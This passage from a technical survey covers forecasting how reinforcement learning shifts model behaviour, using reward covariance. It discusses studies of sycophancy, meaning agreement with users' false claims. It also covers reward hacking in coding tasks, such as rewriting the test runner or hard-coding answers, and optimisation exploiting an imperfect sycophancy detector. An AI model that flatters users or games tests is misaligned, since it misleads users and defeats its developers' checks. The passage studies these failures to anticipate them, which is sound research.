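Newer data suggest that the bias varies widely between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response in three preference datasets validated the user. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (the source of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for validation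 concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate.

For false claims about morality or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because a rater who shares the user's misconception tends to prefer the response that repeats it. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so the large difference there fits the conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the two responses in a Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models rather than from one base policy.

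Sycophancy can also rise when the comparisons show no preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the open model OLMo 3, which is trained partly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a policy to favour chosen responses over rejected ones without a separate reward model. The researchers scored the DPO training pairs with Shapira and colleagues' agreement measure and found that chosen responses were no more agreeable than rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

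Even so, DPO made the model abandon correct answers more often when a user objected, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. In roughly half of the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model abandons correct answers 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs, so that training favoured the small model's responses, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6%.

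The covariance identity can accommodate this result if we use the right reward. Blank and colleagues argue that the reward that best explains such labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. On a question where the model either keeps its answer or gives in, the reward gap for giving in would then be the difference between the two models' log-odds, about 3.3. Only 11 training examples, 0.004% of the total, involve a user correcting a fact. We therefore have to measure the gap on the prompts where the behaviour occurs, because a count of agreement in the training pairs can miss it completely.

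### Reward gaps in public models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps with prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set from Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer to a factual question and adds, "but I'm really not sure". In others, the model has already answered, and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The questions come mainly from TriviaQA and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

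For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. For the agreeing responses, they used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to instruct the model to support the user's stance and not admit that the stance could be wrong. For the correcting responses, they used one to instruct the model to put factual accuracy first. They then scored every response with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

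The mean reward gap was positive, favouring agreement with the user's mistake, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. On most prompts, the mean reward was higher for the correction.

The 30–40% figure has several weaknesses as an estimate of how often optimisation would increase sycophancy:

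- The system prompts change more than agreement. An instruction never to concede a point is likely to produce confident, encouraging answers, and a reward model may like that style whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or sentiment. Style would be a legitimate part of the gap if it accompanied agreement in the base policy's own responses, but here the instructions may have created the link.
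- Equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses make the gap easier to estimate but leave out the base rate p, which the covariance also depends on. Without p for each prompt, we can't tell whether the average covariance is positive.
- Some prompts contain no mistake. In 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts listed, the user suggests the correct answer. Both system prompts should then produce agreement, and the measured gap would mostly reflect style. One of the example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is neither true nor false.
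- Sampling error affects prompts with small gaps. If rewards have the same spread in both groups, the standard error of a gap is about 0.18 times that spread, so some prompts will land on the wrong side of zero.

### From the gap to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 trained on example responses. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap.

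The covariance predicts this direction of change. The match wasn't guaranteed, because the gap came from responses that one model wrote under special instructions, and the change was measured in another model's responses. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the winners. If it consistently scores agreement highly on some question, best-of-N will select agreement there almost by construction. Best-of-N also depends on reward rank, so the result doesn't directly test a tilt or a trained policy. The result also doesn't test the predicted size of the change.

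Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama 3 model with a version trained by PPO and found the PPO version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence because most prompts had a negative gap, so it isn't obvious that the theory predicts an overall increase. The prediction depends on the average of p(1 − p) times the gap, which they do not report.

The PPO model may also have learned from a different reward. Its name includes "segment-ppo", and *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) describes training a reward model to score segments of a response and then using those scores in PPO. If the model came from that method, its reward was probably not one of the three that Shapira and colleagues measured.

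Combining the two kinds of prompt causes another problem, because the behaviours seem to have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from different stages of training. Every model with only the initial training on text shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. But these models largely kept their answers when a user just objected, while all the models with later training gave in more often. A combined rate could therefore rise only because models give in to objections more often.

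Yao and colleagues also point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs its initial confidence. Later training tends to make models more confident, so they can change their answers less often even if the user's claim influences them just as much.

A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison, because only the reward differed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, they gave the judge one set of instructions to reward the value and another to reward its opposite. The instructions to reward supportiveness, for example, favoured responses that "validate their views".

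After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

This is good evidence that a reward favouring agreement makes a trained model more agreeable. But the researchers picked values for which the judge was likely to favour sycophantic responses. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The researchers also did not measure the reward covariance on the test prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have predicted a change of about 3 points.

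### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a way to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. They look for a policy whose probability of agreement is no higher than the base policy's and which is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary tilt. They prove that there is only one such policy, and that it is the tilt by the corrected reward

r − λA.

As before, let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting responses. The tilt keeps agreement at its base rate when they are equal. Subtracting λ multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so we need exp(−βλ)·m₁ = m₀, which gives

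λ = (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀).

If this is negative, the tilt already reduces agreement and λ is zero.

As β approaches zero, λ approaches the mean reward gap, the penalty found earlier. At larger β, λ changes because the tilt gives more weight to the highest rewards in each group. The table shows the exact λ for the four-response example and the resulting probability of agreement. The last column assumes that the detector used to compute A misses half of the warm agreements, those with probability 0.1 out of A's total of 0.2.

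| β | Exact λ | No penalty | Perfect detector | Detector misses half of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.619 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.652 | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.859 | 0.503 | 0.300 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.887 | 0.300 | 0.806 |

With a perfect detector, much of the benefit of optimisation remains. At β = 1, the ordinary tilt raises the average reward from 0.9 to 1.38, and the corrected tilt raises it to 1.17. But the correction only prevents the model from agreeing more often that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Among the responses that agree, the tilt still gives more weight to those with higher reward, so the share that are warm rises from 67% to 94%.

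With the imperfect detector, optimisation shifts probability towards the agreement that escapes the penalty. The error does little harm at β = 0.1, but by β = 3 the penalty has lost most of its effect. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make systematic errors that optimisation can exploit, because agreement is often implicit, for example in which facts a response leaves out.

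The correction also requires knowing which beliefs are false, because it should not penalise agreement with a user who is right. λ differs from prompt to prompt, and calculating it for each one would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single λ that keeps average agreement constant, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

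They did not test the correction. The closest experiment is an earlier one, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic responses. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward and used best-of-N with up to 32 samples to choose feedback on 300 poems. Sycophancy here meant giving more positive feedback when the user claimed to like a poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. It increased with N under the original reward and decreased under the penalised one.

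Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty so that its typical standard deviation was 0.75 times the reward's, without trying to hold sycophancy constant. In the four-response example, this rule gives λ = 1.15, more than the exact correction requires at any β, so agreement would fall below its base rate. Their experiment shows that a penalty can reduce sycophancy, but not whether the exact λ would preserve more of the other benefits of optimisation. They also caution that probes can be brittle.

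## Forecasting reinforcement learning from samples taken before training

Since 2025 several groups have used samples from a model to forecast how reinforcement learning would change its behaviour, and compared the forecasts with real training runs. The simplest method predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common from the sign of its covariance with reward.

### Estimating the slope

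Draw K responses to each of m prompts from the base policy, using the sampling settings that training will use, and record the reward r and feature g of every response. For each prompt, subtract the prompt's average reward from each reward and its average feature value from each feature value. Then multiply the two differences for each response, add up the products and divide by K − 1:

c = Σ (g_j − ḡ)·(r_j − r̄) / (K − 1).

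The average of c over the prompts is an unbiased estimate of the reward covariance. Dividing by K instead of K − 1 would make the estimate too small on average, by half when K = 2, because each response pulls the averages towards its own values.

Suppose four samples for the Sydney question are A, C, C and D. The average reward is 1 and the average agreement is 0.25, so the products of the deviations from these averages are 0.75, 0, 0 and 0.25, and c is 0.33. The true value is 0.13, so four responses to one prompt are too few for a reliable estimate.

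The standard error is the standard deviation of the m values of c, divided by √m. It includes sampling noise within prompts and differences between prompts. It assumes the prompts are independent, so several rewordings of one question should count as one prompt.

The table compares two ways of spending 800 responses. It assumes that every prompt is as noisy as the Sydney question.

| Sample | Standard error, same covariance on every prompt | Standard error, covariances vary with SD 0.2 |
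|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 8 responses each | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 400 prompts, 2 responses each | 0.019 | 0.021 |

More responses per prompt reduce the noise in each value of c, but only more prompts can average out real differences between prompts.

The covariance is a rate per unit of β, and nobody knows in advance which β a training run will correspond to. A forecast can instead measure progress by the gain in average reward. Average reward initially rises at the rate Var₀(r), so the average of g changes by about Cov₀(g, r)/Var₀(r) for each unit of reward gained. With many prompts, the ratio is the average covariance divided by the average variance. In the four-response example, the ratio is 0.265. The tilt at β = 0.1 raises average reward by 0.0492, so the forecast rise in agreement is 0.0131, compared with an actual rise of 0.0139.

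### Why rare behaviours need large samples

Suppose a behaviour has a mean reward gap of 1, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1 both among responses that show it and among those that don't. The next table gives the number of responses to one prompt needed to reduce the standard error to a quarter of the covariance.

| Base probability | Responses needed | Expected examples of the behaviour |
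|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 290 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 32,000 | 32 |

About 30 examples are enough in every row, but a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses requires 500 times as many samples as one that occurs half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the rarer behaviour. The estimated covariance is then zero, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that the behaviour won't grow.

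Computing the reward often takes a lot of compute, while detecting the feature takes little. One can then generate all 32,000 responses, run the detector on each, and score only the responses that have the feature and some of the other responses to the same prompts.

If the behaviour is a specific action, the model's own probabilities can replace most of the sampling. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) made an unbiased estimate of how often small models would take an action as rare as 1 in 100,000 decisions and then win a game. At each decision they computed the exact probability of taking the action and then finishing, and they sampled only the rest of the attempt, with the action excluded. This doesn't work for a behaviour such as flattery, which has too many possible wordings for their probabilities to be added up.

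Instructing the model to show the behaviour takes even less effort, but it may change the style of the responses and therefore the reward gap, as in the sycophancy tests.

### Errors in the feature labels

Suppose a detector flags a share s of the responses that have a behaviour and a share f of those that lack it. If its mistakes are unrelated to reward within each group, the measured covariance is (s − f) times the true one. In the four-response example, a detector with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would give 0.11 instead of 0.13. The measured covariance has the right sign as long as s is larger than f.

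False alarms do more damage when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour has a probability of 0.001 and the detector has s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, only 8% of flagged responses show it. The covariance shrinks by 11%, but the extra noise raises the sample size needed in the last table from 32,000 to about 236,000. The mean reward gap would appear to be 0.08 when it is actually 1. Checking the flagged responses by hand removes most of this problem, and there are few of them to check.

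Detector errors that are correlated with reward can reverse the sign of the measured covariance. If the detector catches every curt agreement in the four-response example but misses three-quarters of the warm ones, the measured covariance is −0.035. Such errors are likely when one language model supplies both the reward and the labels, because a single misreading affects both.

Random noise in the reward is less serious. If a judge's score for the same response varies between calls in a way unrelated to the label, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

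### Forecasts for robots

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the sign of the reward gap to forecast the results of full reinforcement learning runs. They trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a robot trying to follow an instruction. In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one.

| Outcome | Share before training | Mean Robometer score | Change with Robometer (points) | Change with true task completion as reward (points) |
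|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 | +1.6 |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | −21.1 | −15.5 |

Robometer gave opening the wrong drawer a slightly lower score than opening the right one, but both scores were far above the overall average of 0.32. Both behaviours therefore had a positive covariance with reward, about 0.055 for success and 0.041 for the wrong drawer, and both became more common. A physical robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after Robometer training, and 10.0% after training on task completion.

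Luo and colleagues compared the forecast with the outcome in nine studies, and it was right in all nine. They made seven of the forecasts before training. Each needed between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy, while a single training run used 5,040.

Changing the reward also changed the forecast. The researchers returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer now scored 0.19, below the average of 0.27. Training on the new scores increased wrong-drawer failures no more than training on the true completion reward did.

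In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so an attempt that stacked the decoy usually replaced one that would have stacked the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the mean reward of decoy stacks with that of correct stacks, rather than with the average over all attempts. Decoy stacks scored higher in one arrangement, 0.67 against 0.55, and there training raised their share from 20% to 69%. Training eliminated decoy stacks in the other two arrangements.

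The comparison with correct stacks makes sense for a policy whose limited parameters prevent it from exchanging every outcome for every other, the problem raised in the discussion of natural gradients. But a forecaster then has to judge in advance which outcomes compete. The check also uses one attempt per random seed, so if seeds change the starting scene, it compares outcomes across scenes as well as within them.

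The size of the change is harder to forecast. For policies that only chose among fixed sources of random noise, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 over 26 settings. Those predictions used the reward gain each run had reached, so they show that the tilt relates behaviour to reward well, but not that the size of the change could have been forecast before training.

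### Forecasts for language models

Reflection, an AI company, used a similar method while training its open-weight language model Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts made from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. For each behaviour, the company measured two numbers from a few dozen groups of scored responses. One was the share of responses with the behaviour, p. The other was its advantage a, meaning how far its rewards lay above the alternatives in units of the group's standard deviation. The log-odds of the behaviour, L, then follow

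dL/dt ≈ 2k·a·p(1 − p),

where t is training time and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The factor 2p(1 − p) is the one found earlier for ordinary gradients with two responses. Since a·p(1 − p) is the covariance of the behaviour with the rescaled reward, the forecast direction is the one that the covariance identity gives.

The average reward R follows dR/dt = k·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of reward within a group. This also agrees with the covariance identity, because reward rises at the rate σ² under a tilt and GRPO divides by σ, which leaves σ.

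Reflection fitted k on one completed run and reused it for the others. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best reward the starting model reached in a given number of attempts (a pass@k ceiling, with a different k), had a correlation of 0.46. In a linear fit, the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in the actual gains, and the ceiling for about 21%.

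The company also used the same constant to forecast whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. It used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce needless formatting and heavy use of templates. This result is more interesting to a developer worried about side effects, but the evidence for it is weaker. The report doesn't give the number of behaviours forecast or the share of forecasts that were right, and the correlation of 0.79 is for reward only. Reward is also easier to forecast than a side effect, because training optimises it directly.

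The small samples limit the method to fairly common behaviours. In forty groups of 16 responses, for example, a behaviour with probability 0.001 would appear less than once on average.

### Loss of variety

The entropy of a policy is the average of −log π over its own responses, and it measures how varied they are. Its rate of change under a tilt is another case of the covariance identity, with log π_β as the feature. This feature changes with β, but the extra term from the product rule is the average of r − r̄, which is zero. Hence

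d/dβ H(π_β) = −Cov_β(log π_β, r).

Entropy falls when likely responses tend to have higher rewards than unlikely ones. To first order, the fall is β times the covariance between log-probability and reward. In the four-response example this covariance is 0.108 at β = 0, so the forecast fall at β = 0.1 is 0.011 nats. The actual fall is 0.012, from 1.221 to 1.209 nats. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the same formula for a small natural-gradient step on whole responses. It also considers a reward equal to a response's log-probability divided by its length. With this reward, likely responses score higher almost by definition, so training reduces entropy.

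Researchers usually measure entropy one token at a time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied why it drops sharply early in training. They derived that the change in entropy is driven by the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits, the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. They report that the covariance and the change in entropy matched exactly in their experiments, and that the covariance was positive during most of training.

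*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested this formula on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters under six versions of reinforcement learning. Between successive checkpoints, the covariance gave the right direction for the change in entropy in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%. Wrong answers generally had higher token entropy than right answers to the same questions. This suggests that the models were more certain when they were right, which fits a positive covariance.

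However, Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance from the actual logit changes. Once these are known, the formula is just the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and its accuracy shows mainly that the steps were small. A forecast has to use the reward instead of the logit changes.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) made that substitution and found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change in five training set-ups. The paper attributes this to the optimiser. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. Noise may also have contributed, because both quantities fluctuated a lot from step to step. Whatever the cause, the weak correlations are a reason not to use the reward covariance to forecast single training steps.

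### When a behaviour will take over

Many developers most want to know when a behaviour will become a problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this for reward hacking in programming tasks. They collected 325 training runs in which a model could solve a task honestly or exploit a loophole. In one set-up, the model could write its own version of the function that ran the tests, and in the other it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

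A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset. This may be partly because the covariance of hacking with reward depends on more than the initial rate. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check. Let h be the share of responses that hack and o the share that neither hack nor solve the problem. If everything compiles and every hack succeeds, the covariance is 3·h·o.

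| Model | Hacks | Honest solutions | Failures | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak programmer | 1% | 20% | 79% | 0.024 |
| Strong programmer | 2% | 70% | 28% | 0.017 |

The strong programmer hacks twice as often at first, but hacking gives it less of an advantage, because most of its other responses already earn the full reward. This explanation also fits the observation that hacking took over sooner when easy problems came first in training. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions provided too little competition on the hard problems at the end.

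The covariance under the base policy predicts that hacking will initially grow whenever some responses hack and some fail, but even it could not have predicted the time of onset. From the same starting model, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses sampled per problem, and it differed between repeated runs of one recipe. The covariance is the same in all of these cases because it does not depend on the training recipe.

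Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that learns the missing information from earlier runs. It tracks the probability of an honest solution, a hack or a failure on each problem. At each step it draws outcomes from these probabilities, computes each outcome's reward relative to others on the same problem, and adjusts the probabilities on all problems. The strength of these adjustments, including the effect of one problem on another, is fitted to real runs.

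The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used on eight new recipes for a model with 4 billion. It predicted the median onset of hacking with an error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each new recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much by chance. The simulator also helped choose problem orders in which hacking took hold 96.6% later on average than in four standard orders.

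SimHack's success depends on runs from the same environment, with the same pool of problems, in which hacking has already appeared. A developer facing a new loophole would have no such runs, so they would have the covariance but not the simulator.

### Behaviours that never get sampled

The covariance weights every possible response by its probability, but training uses only the sampled responses. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this difference in language models of about 11 million parameters that played a text game. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the chest has changed and only a hammer works. In the reliable version, after the key has failed twice and one attempt remains, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 35%. A positive reward gap at that point favours switching to the hammer.

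The researchers varied how often the games used to train the base model showed this switch, then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the base model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The key was usually the right choice elsewhere in the game, so rewards for using it probably also made the model more likely to use it where it was wrong.

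Of the 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine chest-like obstacles, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and 19 learned to switch for some. Across 400 runs, a run's success depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one win by switching. When the base model's probabilities implied about 10 such groups over the whole run, one run in ten succeeded. Half succeeded at about 35 groups, and nine in ten at about 80.

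The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose an attempt switches and wins with probability 0.0001. A group of 16 then contains a win with probability 0.0016, so getting 35 successful groups takes about 22,000 groups, or 350,000 attempts. With larger groups, the same number of attempts gives fewer groups. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 succeeded with groups of 256.

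More training can produce a behaviour that a shorter run seemed to rule out. For the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned, the researchers increased the training budget four- and eightfold. The forecast from the count was 15.1 successes in 20 runs, and 15 succeeded.

In a further 910 runs with other optimisers, learning rates and model sizes, the number of groups required was different, but the group count still predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. The models had at most 85 million parameters and were trained only on this game, so the figure of 35 shouldn't be applied to large language models. But it is probably true for large language models too that a positive covariance doesn't ensure that a very rare behaviour will become more common in a run of ordinary length, and that the absence of growth in a short run is weak evidence about a long one.

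### Using policies trained on other rewards

A developer who has already trained models on several rewards can forecast more than the initial slope. Hamidieh and colleagues' method, PoEM, uses the fact that if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, adding the old policies' changes in log-probability with the same weights gives the new tilted policy.

When a new reward's weights are unknown, developers score a small sample of responses with it and centre the scores within each prompt. They then find the weighted sum of the old policies' log-probability changes that best fits these scores. The fit uses the covariances between the new reward and the earlier changes, much like the natural gradient's projection. This gives a policy that developers can sample from to look for any behaviour, without having chosen it beforehand.

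The method worked well when the new reward was a combination of old ones. On mathematics problems, with rewards that combined correctness and response length, its accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of real training and its average response length was within 15 tokens. With policies trained on several reward models, it recovered between 78% and 108% of the reward gain. With simple programmed rewards, it needed its overall strength adjusted because the training recipes for those rewards ignored the reward's scale.

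Entirely new rewards were harder to forecast. Before generating any text, Hamidieh and colleagues calculated how much of each new reward's variation the old policies could explain on held-out responses. A prediction failed if it neither recovered half of the reward gain nor came closer to the trained policy than the base model was. Of the 23 predictions classed as reliable based on this score, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

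These tests measured reward, overall similarity to the trained policy and a few chosen behaviours such as length. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether PoEM can predict unintended effects, and they point out that a rare way of exploiting the reward might not appear in the calibration sample.
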